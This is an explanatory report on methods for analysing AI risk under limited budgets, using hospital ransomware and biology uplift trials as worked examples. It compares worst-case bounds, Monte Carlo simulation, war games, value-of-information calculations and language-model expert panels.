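# Choosing between worst-case analysis, Monte Carlo simulation and war games for AI risk on a limited budget

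## What scenario analysis is and how the three methods differ

Scenario analysis is a way of judging risk by working out, event by event, how a starting condition could lead to harm. Each sequence of events is a scenario. In one possible AI scenario, a criminal group gets hold of an AI agent (a program, built on a language model, that can carry out a long task by itself). The agent finds an unpatched server at a hospital, the group locks the patient records and demands a ransom, and clinics close until the records are restored. Nuclear engineers were listing such sequences for reactor accidents in the 1970s, and analysts of terrorism and war have their own versions. People who assess AI have only recently begun to borrow this approach.

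Listing scenarios takes little effort, but analyzing one in detail means estimating every step, the probability of each and the size of the resulting harm. The evaluation budget, meaning the expert time, money and test runs available before the decision, seldom covers many such analyses, so an analyst has to choose what kind of answer to look for. Worst-case analysis judges an option by the most severe outcome that the stated assumptions allow. Monte Carlo simulation draws uncertain inputs at random many times to build a distribution of outcomes. In a war game, people play the opposing parties and respond to each other's moves.

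### Risk as three questions

All of these methods need some idea of what a risk is. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that a risk analysis is an answer to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each scenario then gets a triplet (s, p, x), which stands for the scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

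R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, use almost the same definition for AI. The table below applies it to a group of hospitals over one year. The numbers are illustrative, and at most one scenario can happen in a year.

| Scenario | Chance in a year | Loss | Chance of a loss at least this large |
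|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals steal patient records, care continues | 8% | $5 million | 11.2% |
| Criminals lock the records, clinics close for a week | 3% | $30 million | 3.2% |
| The attack spreads through a shared supplier, several hospitals close for weeks | 0.2% | $450 million | 0.2% |

The last column adds up the probabilities from the bottom. Plotting it against the loss gives what Kaplan and Garrick call the risk curve. Multiplying probability by loss would hide the difference between the second and third rows. Both come to $0.9 million a year, although the hospital group would probably recover from the second loss and might not survive the third. Kaplan and Garrick thought the common formula "probability times consequence" misleading for this reason. The three products add up to an expected loss of $2.2 million a year, although none of the possible yearly losses is that amount.

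Because nobody can list every scenario, Kaplan and Garrick added a row for all the ones the analyst has not thought of, and asked what probability the evidence supports for that row. One piece of evidence is always available, which is that nothing in the row has happened yet. This evidence is stronger the longer people have been watching. Thousands of reactor-years without a surprise provide considerable evidence, while two months with a new AI model provide almost none, so the extra row probably deserves more weight in AI work than it had in nuclear engineering.

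Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, also suggests starting with a clear written description of what happens when everything goes to plan. For the AI agent, that might be a security firm using it to find the holes in a hospital's network before anyone else does. The scenarios are then departures from that plan.

### Scenarios, forecasts and capability tests

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) classes scenario analysis as a way of identifying risks by reasoning forward from a starting point, and leaves estimating likelihood to other techniques. An analyst can study the loss of a shared hospital supplier in great detail while thinking it very unlikely. A forecaster, by contrast, commits to what will happen, or at least to a probability that it will.

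Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI governance, recommends judging a strategy against several plausible futures rather than a single predicted one. (It uses "scenario" in a broader sense, to mean a whole future.) The main reason is that forecasts about AI have been poor. Forecasters prefer to start from the frequency of similar past events, but many AI questions have no precedent. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance, according to one analysis. A second analysis, of other AI questions, found better results. This evidence is several years old, so it should be given limited weight. Scenario analysis and forecasting also help each other. If a strategy works in some futures and fails in others, forecasters can focus on which of those futures are more likely.

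A capability test measures what an AI system can do under set conditions. Cybench, for instance, consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and the score is the share that a model solves. A high score points to what Kaplan and Garrick call a hazard, meaning a source of danger. They wrote that the ocean is also a hazard, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small in an ocean liner. A hospital's risk from a capable agent likewise depends on its backups, its staff and how many criminals try to attack it. For Touzet and colleagues, a capability score is therefore an input to a risk model and should never be mistaken for the result.

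There is some evidence for keeping an AI's abilities separate from the risk it creates. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. They held the AI's abilities fixed at the best level of October 2025 and estimated the uplift, the increase in attackers' success or number of attempts due to AI. Expected losses rose in seven scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs, and fell in ransomware against large companies and espionage by states. The falls are doubtful, since Murray and colleagues attribute them partly to using language models in place of human experts, which gave narrower ranges than the baseline. Still, the same level of ability led to quite different changes in estimated risk.

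### Chance, ignorance and other people's choices

Suppose a hospital knows from years of drills that 3 in 100 of its staff click on a fake email. Whether anyone clicks on a real attack email next Tuesday is still a matter of chance, and no research can settle it beforehand. The hospital also doesn't know whether emails from an AI agent would fool 3 in 100 or 10 in 100, but it could learn more about that by running a test. If it trains its staff until hardly anyone clicks, criminals may respond by choosing to give up on email and phone the help desk with a cloned voice instead.

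Specialists call the first two kinds aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. An appendix to the US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) illustrates them with a detector. Even somebody who knows its rate of false alarms cannot say whether one will sound today. The distinction matters for spending because research can narrow a gap in knowledge (or widen it, by turning up something nobody had considered), whereas the main way to reduce chance false alarms is to use a more reliable detector. For AI, epistemic uncertainty is the larger of the two, as Touzet and colleagues argue. There is little history to go on, and outside researchers cannot see much of what developers see. The developers also have no blueprint for predicting a model's behaviour, because they train it on data instead of designing it part by part.

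Not everyone treats other people's choices as a separate kind of uncertainty. The National Academies classify attackers' goals and motives as lack of knowledge. Darby's *Evaluating Risk from Acts of Terrorism with Belief and Fuzzy Sets* does much the same, on the grounds that an earthquake is random but a terrorist act is deliberate, and the attacker knows what is coming while the defender does not. This is strictly correct, but what the defender doesn't know can change as soon as the defence changes. A fact about the attackers in March may be false by May because of what the hospital did in April. Murray and colleagues mention that the ransomware group Cl0p, which was known for both encrypting and stealing its victims' files, now increasingly just steals them. A hospital that had spent its whole security budget on backups would have prepared for the encryption but not the theft. An adversary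 model is any representation of an opponent who chooses in response to the defences, and a war game is an adversary model that uses people.

### One attack, three kinds of answer

Hospitals make a fair test case because the harm from cyberattacks on them is fairly well documented. Cybercriminals targeted health care more than any other critical-infrastructure sector in 2025, according to the FBI official in EIN Presswire's *FBI Co-deputy Director Andrew Bailey discusses current cyber and physical threats*, who described diverted ambulances and delayed cancer and heart treatment. Fox News' *Hospital cyberattacks threaten patient safety* reports that when ransomware hit the University of Mississippi Medical Center, clinics closed across the state and staff lost normal access to medical records. Suppose a company is about to release an AI agent and wants to know what could happen if criminals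 used it to attack hospital networks.

A worst-case analysis would give the company an upper bound on the harm. The analyst assumes that the attack succeeds at every step and works out how bad the result could be, without estimating probabilities. For a hospital group, that could mean every system down at once, no usable backups, and ambulances diverted until the systems are rebuilt. *Risk Assessment*, by Haugen and Rausand, defines the worst-case accident scenario as the one with the highest consequence that is physically possible. Read literally, that could mean every hospital in the country down together, so analysts often use a reasonable worst case, a severe scenario within stated limits of plausibility. The bound has to be well above the average cost of a healthcare data breach, which IBM put at $6.64 million in 2026, according to *Healthcare data breaches cost $6.64M on average* (Diaz,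 2026). It also depends on the analyst's assumptions. For example, the ransom caps the loss only if paying gets the files back. In an attack that the security firm Sysdig attributes to an AI agent, the agent used an essentially random encryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the data even by paying, according to ITPro's *It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*.

A Monte Carlo simulation would give the company a distribution of expected annual losses. The analyst sets a range for each uncertain quantity: how many groups try, how often, how likely an attempt is to succeed and what a success costs. A computer draws one value from each range and multiplies them. One draw might be 5 groups, 2 attempts each, a 1% chance of success and a loss of $20 million, for an expected loss of $2 million a year. The next might be 10 groups, 4 attempts each, 5% and $60 million,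 for an expected loss of $120 million. After ten thousand draws, the analyst can see what share of them exceeds any given amount. Murray and colleagues' models work in roughly this way. The spread in their results represents how unsure the experts are about the average annual loss, not how much losses would vary from year to year. In the one model that human experts worked on, a few very bad draws pulled the average increase above the range that held the middle half of the draws. Tail risk, the part of the total that comes from rare and very large losses, shows up in a simulation this way.

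A war game would give the company a record of moves and countermoves, and of the players' reasons for them. A few people who know ransomware well play the gang and its agent, others play the hospital's security staff, its managers and a software supplier, and an umpire rules on what works. In one game, the gang locks the records and the hospital restores them from backups. The gang then threatens to publish the files, which it copied before locking them. The hospital cuts its link to the supplier to stop the spread, then discovers that its laboratory results travel over that link, which perhaps nobody had considered before the game. The company gets no probabilities, because one game follows only one path. With other players, the gang might have attacked the supplier first.

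The company can use the bound to learn how bad things could get, the simulation to estimate how likely losses of various sizes are, and the game to explore what the other side might do. It can also use the results of one method in another. For example, it could add the broken laboratory link to the simulation as a new scenario, with a range for how long it lasts, and use a bound to cover whatever nobody can put a range on. Touzet and colleagues looked at five fields, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all of them combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilistic estimates of the rest. Koessler and Schuett also advise AI companies against relying on a single technique. Both recommendations draw on practice in other industries, not on trials with AI systems.

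### Why detailed analysis is costly for AI

There are very few past attacks by AI agents from which to estimate how often they will happen, whereas an engineer can estimate how often a turbine will trip from the records of similar turbines. Sysdig called one case the first documented ransomware operation run entirely by a language model, but ITPro reports that a human had set up the infrastructure, found the first passwords and chosen the victim. In September 2026 attackers encrypted 37 machines belonging to a group of UK schools, apparently with a person choosing the steps and an AI model handling the retries. Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise* (2026) reports that the security firm Bitdefender called it the first such case it had documented in Europe. If the report behind CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks,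 new report finds* (2026) is right, ransomware attacks already commonly involve AI in some way, but counting those attacks doesn't measure how much the AI contributed, which is the number an analyst needs.

Ordinary records of cybercrime are also skewed, as Murray and colleagues point out. Attackers mostly reveal their successes, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Nobody can work out how often attacks succeed without knowing how many fail.

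Specialists have to fill the gaps through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities and ranges from them. Few are available; when Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine accepted. For a single scenario, ransomware against small businesses, each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability. That made 50 estimates, each with a range and a rationale, followed by a second round after a discussion. Murray and colleagues say this process takes weeks or months.

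GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in May 2024, and by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 was solving 55%. The five levels of ability are meant to let the analyst look up the estimates for a stronger model's score without consulting the experts again. But they don't account for how criminals and hospitals keep adapting to each other, and Murray and colleagues warn that data more than a year old may no longer describe the situation. They present their results as illustrations, not a forecast, and for now they advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

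## Stating the decision and pricing the analysis

A risk study is worth paying for only if its result could change what somebody does. Before modelling anything, the analyst should therefore write down the options, the threshold at which one option becomes better than another, and the findings that would move the estimate past that threshold. This also makes it harder to conclude afterwards that the results support the option people already preferred.

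Suppose the company with the AI agent can release it now or hold it back for three months while hospitals repair a weakness in their software. The hazard is that criminals may be able to use the agent to exploit that weakness. The company thinks there is a 4% chance that they can, in which case releasing now will lead to a loss of 500. Delay prevents the loss but costs 30 in missed sales. (The amounts are invented, in millions of dollars, and the company counts the hospitals' losses as its own.)

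Releasing has an expected loss of 20 (4% of 500). This is less than the loss of 30 from the other option, so release is the default. The threshold is a 6% chance of the loss (30/500), where the two options have the same expected loss. A finding should therefore stop the release if it raises the estimate from 4% to 7%, but not if it raises it only to 5%.

Sometimes a regulator sets the threshold. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of the limits that numerical risk estimates would make possible for AI. An analyst working to such a limit doesn't have to put a price on a catastrophe, but still has to say in advance which findings would show that the system exceeds it.

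### What a study is worth

The value of information is the expected cost of the best choice today, minus the expected cost of seeing a study's result first and then making the best choice:

VOI = minₐ E[C(a)] − E_y[ minₐ E[C(a) | y] ]

Here a is an option, C(a) is its cost and y is the result of the study.

A perfect study would always show whether the hazard is real. The company would delay in the 4% of cases where it is, at a cost of 30, and release in the others at no cost. The expected cost is therefore 1.2 with the study and 20 without it, so perfect information is worth 18.8. The company can reject any study of this hazard that costs more than 18.8 on price alone.

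Real studies are imperfect. Suppose one detects the hazard 70% of the time and raises a false alarm in 10% of the safe cases. In 1,000 such decisions, the hazard would be real in 40. The study would detect 28 of those, miss 12, and raise 96 false alarms. Delaying after all 124 alarms would cost 3,720, and the 12 missed cases would cost 6,000. The average is 9.72 per decision, so the study is worth 20 − 9.72, or about 10.3. More than three-quarters of the alarms are false, but the company should still delay after every one, because the chance of the loss after an alarm is 23%, up from 4%.

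Leaving an option off the list can make a study look much more valuable than it is. Perhaps the company could sell the agent only to customers it has vetted, which would cost 8 in missed sales and cut the possible loss to a quarter. The expected cost would then be 8 plus 4% of 125, or 13, and vetted sales would become the new default. The same study would be worth only 3.3, because the company would already have a cheap way to protect itself.

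The cost of a study also includes any delay to the release. If three months of delay cost 30, a one-month wait for the result costs about 10, which cancels nearly all of the study's value even before its fee is counted. A study that runs while the company is still finishing the product avoids this cost.

### When the 4% is itself in doubt

The company may not trust its 4% estimate. This table shows what the same study is worth at other probabilities, for the original two options.

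| Chance that the hazard is real | Best choice without a study | Value of perfect information | Value of the imperfect study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Release | 2.4 | 0 |
| 1% | Release | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| 2% | Release | 9.4 | 3.6 |
| 4% | Release | 18.8 | 10.3 |
| 6% | Either | 28.2 | 16.9 |
| 10% | Delay | 27.0 | 10.2 |
| 20% | Delay | 24.0 | 0 |

The study is worth most at the threshold, where the choice between releasing and delaying is closest. Below about 0.9% the company should release even after an alarm, and above about 16% it should delay even without one, so the result can't change the decision. Two managers who put the chance at 4% and 10% would disagree about whether to release, but they should agree to pay about 10 for the study.

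The 4% might also be an average of experts who disagree. If half of them say 3% and half say 5%, finding out which half is right is worth nothing, because both figures are below the 6% threshold for delaying. If half say 1% and half say 7%, it is worth 2.5, because the company would delay if 7% were right. If three-quarters say 1% and a quarter say 13%, it is worth almost 9. The average is 4% each time, so the analyst needs to ask for the individual estimates as well.

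Two studies can be worth less together than the sum of their separate values. In the last case, a company that has learned which experts are right would gain only about another 1.5 from the imperfect study. If it runs the imperfect study first, learning which experts are right is worth nothing, because it should follow the study's result at both 1% and 13%.

Murray and colleagues also recommend spending on whatever has the highest value of information, but they define this as whatever could most raise or lower the uncertainty about the risk. That isn't quite the same, because settling whether the chance is 3% or 5% reduces the uncertainty without helping the company to choose. Their two ways of finding candidates for study are still useful. A sensitivity analysis shows which input most raises the top of the risk range, and a comparison of the experts' answers shows which disagreement most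 affects the result. The analyst then has to check whether settling that input or disagreement could move the estimate across the threshold.

### What the methods cost

The best-documented prices are for expert elicitation. SaferAI, which produced the nine cyberattack models described earlier, found that a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from experts who know both AI and the field in question. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) puts specialists' fees at several hundred dollars an hour. If part-time means ten hours a week, a panel of nine experts would work 360 hours in four weeks, which would cost $108,000 at $300 an hour.

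The time an elicitation takes can be a bigger problem than the fee. In a Delphi study, the most common form of elicitation, experts give estimates, read a summary of each other's reasoning and then revise their estimates. A study with three rounds usually takes three to four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz. The US nuclear regulator's risk assessment of five nuclear plants took several hundred experts and several years.

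SaferAI saves some effort by not asking how AI changes a step that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time, since there is little room for improvement. It also ran an inexpensive check on one reviewer by giving him twelve probabilities, three of which it had falsified along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three, which is reassuring about him, but one person and three planted errors make a weak test.

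Neither SaferAI nor Lorenz and Fritz give a price for a war game about AI or for a desk bound, in which an analyst works out a worst case from documents and a few phone calls. Figures may well exist elsewhere, particularly for military games. Until an analyst has a quote, they can only estimate the cost by counting people and hours.

Human trials need far more hours than any of these. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) scheduled 153 participants for 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. Participants attended 37 on average, for a total of about 22,600 paid hours. By contrast, Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's expert panel with language models in place of the experts, and each run took about 11 minutes.

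| Method | Effort for one question | Approximate fee | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model panel | 11 minutes | $11 or $76, depending on the model | Reported by Lorenz and Fritz; excludes the time to write the questions |
| Desk bound | Two analysts for two days | $9,600 | Guess, at $300 an hour |
| War game | Ten people for one day, plus a day each to prepare | $48,000 | Guess, at $300 an hour |
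| Elicited risk model | Nine experts, up to a month part-time | $108,000 | Duration from Murray and colleagues; hours and rate assumed |
| Randomized trial | 153 participants for eight weeks | $450,000 in wages, before laboratory and staff | Hours from Hong and colleagues; $20 an hour assumed |

All of these fees are small next to the $10.3 million the imperfect study was worth to the company. But delaying the release for an eight-week trial would cost about $18 million, which is more than the study is worth. The fees would matter much more to a hospital or a small charity, because it has less money and less at stake in any one decision.

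### A costly trial with a wide answer

A trial provides the most direct evidence of uplift, because researchers can compare what people manage with AI and without it. There was good reason to run one in biology, because nobody knew whether a model's high test scores would translate into help for a beginner at a laboratory bench. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outscoring 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by one of the trial's researchers for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems.

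Hong and colleagues randomly assigned people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with their safety filters switched off. Everybody worked without human guidance on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main endpoint, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

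The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half. Eight weeks of work by 153 people did not establish whether AI helped with the full set of tasks.

The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had forecast 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If the company's study detected the hazard 36% of the time instead of 70%, its value would fall from 10.3 to 3.9. Their pilot had made the tasks look easier than they were, and Hong and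 colleagues now suggest larger pilots.

The other results are more favourable to AI. The AI group had more people reach the step than the internet group did for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of the AI group grew cells successfully, against 55.3% of the internet group. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main endpoint. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, describes the results as a positive trend that is not statistically significant.

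Whether the trial was worth its cost depends on the size of effect that would change a decision. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a finding of fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. An effect that large looks unlikely for beginners using the models of mid-2025. But someone who would act on a twofold uplift has learned little from the trial. The forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts, but they may partly have been copying their peers, and a narrower range isn't necessarily more accurate.

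Elicitation can at least address the quantity that policymakers care about, which no laboratory trial measures. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 general forecasters on the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several specified abilities. A government that would act at 1% would therefore want to know whether models have those abilities. But such estimates call for caution, because specialists forecast that 27% of the AI group in the trial would finish, about five times the share that did.

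Trial results also go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues published theirs six months after the last session, and they warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst the most advanced models could do. Murray and colleagues built their risk models on benchmark scores partly because anyone can cheaply rerun a benchmark on a new model. A compromise is to test people at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues did this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, with beginners who had either AI or only the internet. Such a test needs no laboratory, but it can't show whether someone has the manual skill to do the work.

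### Language models in place of experts

A panel of language models costs far less than a panel of experts, but it is useful only if its estimates are good. SaferAI gave one model five expert profiles, such as an operator who tests companies' defences by attacking them, and averaged the answers. It then ran four tests. The model could tell hard hacking puzzles from easy ones by their descriptions. Its estimates of uplift generally rose with the difficulty of the puzzles that an attacker's AI could solve. The estimates also moved in the right direction when SaferAI made the attacker or the defender stronger, and they were close to those of one of two groups of human experts.

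The first test has known answers, but only to puzzles. The other three show that the estimates are consistent with each other and resemble what some experts think, but not that they are correct. Agreement with one group may not mean much. In an earlier SaferAI study that Lorenz and Fritz repeated, two human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, so a model could hardly have agreed with both.

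SaferAI's ransomware model allows a closer comparison, because human experts and a language model both estimated its inputs. Murray and colleagues report that the language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences compound when the simulation multiplies the inputs, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language model's. The language model also sometimes gave a lower uplift for a more capable AI, which makes no sense when the more capable AI can do everything the weaker one can.

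The choice of language model also matters a great deal. Lorenz and Fritz used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since overtaken. Without AI, the ransomware scenario has 10 criminal groups making 200 attempts each per year. For the most capable AI, the human experts' median estimates were 30 groups and 400 attempts each, compared with 27 and 310 from GPT-5.1 and 175 and 900 from Claude Opus 4.1. Multiplying these medians gives roughly 12,000 attempts a year for the humans, 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Claude. The models' written reasons did not help in choosing between them, because both sets included the same obstacles, such as law enforcement and a crowded market.

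Lorenz and Fritz also tested the models on questions with known answers. They hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other systems' scores. The two models were wrong by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for taking the mean of the other scores. However, the panels' ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases. Ranges that are too narrow can understate the value of information. If a panel puts the chance of the hazard between 3% and 5% when the range should be 1% to 13%, the company will see no point in estimating it more precisely, although doing so could reverse its decision.

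An ambiguous question can mislead a whole panel. The briefing for the ransomware scenario stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000 on average. SaferAI wanted estimates of the second figure, but four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from the product of the two, about $165,000. After seeing the group's summary, the one Claude panelist that had read the question correctly judged its own estimate an outlier and cut it from $575,000 to $275,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the cause in the models' reasoning records and reworded the question. In the rerun, which might have taken months with a human panel, every panelist started within 6% of $550,000.

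An analyst can use language models for a first pass over all the inputs, then give the human experts only those that could move the result across the threshold. Counts of attackers and attempts should usually be among them. For the first pass, using two different models is better than adding more profiles to one. After discussion, profiles running on the same model differed by only 0.5 percentage points, while the same profile on different models still differed by 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging the uncertainty by the disagreement between models and by the spread of the first-round answers, which panelists give before seeing the others' answers.

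## When worst-case analysis is enough

The company with the AI agent needed the probability that criminals would exploit the weakness because it could lose 500 if they did, much more than the 30 it would lose by delaying. If the worst possible loss were 25, the company would lose less by releasing the agent than by delaying it, even if criminals were certain to exploit the weakness. It would then not need to know whether the chance was 1% or 13%. An analyst who can show this in two days has no reason to spend a month on expert estimates.

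### Working out a bound

For each uncertain input, the analyst writes down the lowest and highest values that count as plausible, with a reason for each limit. They then set every input at its harmful end at the same time, compute the harm, and compare it with the largest loss that the decision-maker can tolerate. The decision-maker should name that loss beforehand, because it is tempting to raise it once the result is in. In symbols, the bound is

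B = max H(x), over all x in P

where x is a set of values for the inputs, H(x) is the harm that follows from them, and P contains every plausible set.

Suppose a group of 12 hospitals could survive losing $50 million in a year (all figures here are invented). It wants an AI agent to reorder gloves and syringes, but worries that a fault could make the agent buy things nobody needs. The bank blocks any spending above $20,000 a day per hospital, and a member of staff reads the orders at least every ten days. The analyst assumes that the agent spends the full amount every day at every hospital, suppliers take nothing back, and the group switches the agent off once somebody notices. The group would then lose $2.4 million, which it could survive. Every other outcome within these limits is milder, so the analysis of this scenario can stop there without estimating how likely the fault is.

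This bound is convincing because the bank and the staff enforce the limits. Instructing the agent to spend no more than $20,000 would not be enough, since a faulty agent might exceed the limit. The bound covers only needless purchases. A failure to order syringes needs a separate bound, perhaps based on how many weeks of stock the hospitals keep.

The same method can't show that the risk of a ransomware attack is acceptable. At the harmful end, the attackers reach all 12 hospitals, each stays closed for 30 days, and each loses $1.5 million a day. The bound is $540 million, more than ten times what the group can survive. The risk may still be acceptable, because the worst case may be very unlikely. If each of the three inputs had a 1 in 20 chance of reaching its harmful end, and the three were independent, all three would do so in only 1 in 8,000 attacks. They are probably not independent,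 since attackers who are good enough to reach every hospital may also be good at keeping them closed. The group can conclude from an intolerable bound only that it needs a safeguard or a closer look.

The analyst might begin a closer look with the input that is cheapest to check. If a drill shows that the hospitals can restore their records from backups within five days, the bound falls to $90 million, which is still too high. The group could then split its network so that no attack can spread to more than four hospitals. That would lower the bound to $30 million, which is low enough. The five-day limit holds only if the attackers cannot destroy the backups first, so the analyst has to test it against someone trying to break it. If the safeguards cost too much, the group will have to pay for an analysis that estimates probabilities.

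The harmful end of an input's range is not always obvious. Cutting a hospital off from the network quickly is good in a real attack but bad in a false alarm. An analyst who is unsure can compute the harm at both ends of each range, which means eight combinations for three inputs. The harm can also peak between the ends. For example, a moderate ransom demand probably costs victims the most, because a small ransom costs little and nobody can pay an enormous one.

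An analyst can use bounds to quickly screen a long list of scenarios and drop those that cannot change the decision. But forty dropped scenarios with a bound of $2.4 million each could together cost up to $96 million if they all happened in one year, nearly twice what the hospital group can survive. The analyst should therefore also compare the sum of the dropped scenarios' bounds with the tolerable loss.

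### Choosing between options without probabilities

A range of estimates can sometimes settle a choice even when nobody knows where in the range the true value lies. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, gives the example of a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. The regulator should adopt it, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost.

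When the ranges overlap, the analyst needs a rule for choosing. Under maximin, they choose the option whose worst payoff is best. Under minimax regret, they work out how much worse each option would be than the best choice in hindsight, and choose the option for which that gap is smallest at its largest. If u(a, s) is the payoff of option a in situation s, the two rules are:

Maximin: choose a to maximise minₛ u(a, s)

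Minimax regret: choose a to minimise maxₛ [max_b u(b, s) − u(a, s)]

The rules can disagree. This table borrows the payoffs of two options from Sunstein and attaches them to an AI release.

| Option | Criminals cannot misuse the agent | Criminals can misuse it | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell to vetted customers | 10 | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| Sell to everyone | 15 | −6 | −6 | 1 |

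Maximin favours vetted sales, because their worst outcome is −5 and the worst outcome of selling to everyone is −6. Minimax regret favours selling to everyone, because that can turn out at most 1 worse than vetted sales, whereas vetted sales can turn out 5 worse. Selling to everyone looks more sensible if a difference of 1 hardly matters to the company, but vetted sales are easier to defend if that difference would bankrupt it. Both rules would favour vetted sales if the worst outcome of selling to everyone were below −10.

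Minimax regret has its own weakness, which is that adding an option can change the choice between the others even if the new option ranks last. Suppose somebody proposes a third option, a costly repair programme with a payoff of 4 if criminals can misuse the agent and −20 if they can't. The largest regrets are now 9 for vetted sales, 10 for selling to everyone and 35 for the repair programme, so the rule switches from selling to everyone to vetted sales. An analyst who uses the rule should check that the ranking stays the same when they remove the options nobody would choose.

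An analyst using maximin can rule out an option without finding its exact worst case, which would be expensive. It is enough to find one plausible case that is worse than the worst case of another option. In the earlier example, delay costs the company 30 whatever happens. Once the analyst has found one plausible attack in which vetted sales cost 133 and another in which open release costs 500, maximin rules out both options, whether or not some other attack would cost even more.

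*Sequential Additivity in Distributionally Robust Ranking and Selection* (Li, Wan and Hong, 2025) proves a version of this for computer simulations with noisy results. The goal is to find the option with the lowest average loss under its own worst assumptions. With k options and m sets of assumptions, there are k × m combinations to test. Any method that is sure to find the best option as the number of runs grows without limit must keep testing all m combinations for that option, but one is enough for each of the others. The total is therefore k + m − 1 combinations, or 12 instead of 40 for five options and eight sets of assumptions.

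Their simplest method starts with one run of every combination. Each round then adds one run to every combination of the option that currently looks best, and one to the worst-looking combination of each other option. Finally, the analyst picks the option that has led in the most rounds. With 400 runs and 40 combinations, an even split gives each combination 10 runs. This method gets 30 rounds out of the same 400 runs, so an option that leads throughout gets 31 runs for each of its combinations. If an option looks best only because its early runs were lucky, the extra runs will tend to reveal that.

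Li and his co-authors also show that the method can stop testing a losing option's true worst case after a few runs and still reject the option correctly, because another bad case is enough to rule it out. The method must keep testing every case for the winning option, since a single neglected case could overturn the result. The proofs assume that the analyst already has the full list of assumptions and that the noise is independent and follows a bell curve. Losses that come mainly from rare disasters don't follow a bell curve, so an analyst of AI risk should treat the result as a guide to where to look first.

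### How regulators have used worst cases

From the late 1950s, US nuclear regulators required any company that wanted to build a reactor to show that people nearby would be safe in the "maximum credible accident". This worst case was usually the break of a large cooling pipe, with the building around the reactor still intact. WASH-740, a 1957 study for the Atomic Energy Commission, assumed a worse accident in which half of the reactor's radioactive products escaped into the air. It estimated up to 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in damage. Its only estimates of the probability were experts' guesses, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year.

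A 1965 update covered larger reactors and estimated up to 45,000 deaths. The commission did not publish it, and the papers came out only in 1973. Figures like these could not show that any reactor was safe enough to approve, and without probabilities they gave engineers little help in choosing between designs. The results of a credible-accident analysis, meanwhile, depended on which accidents engineers counted as credible. F. R. Farmer, a British safety specialist, argued in 1967 that there was no logical way to separate credible accidents from incredible ones, and proposed assessing the whole range by probability.

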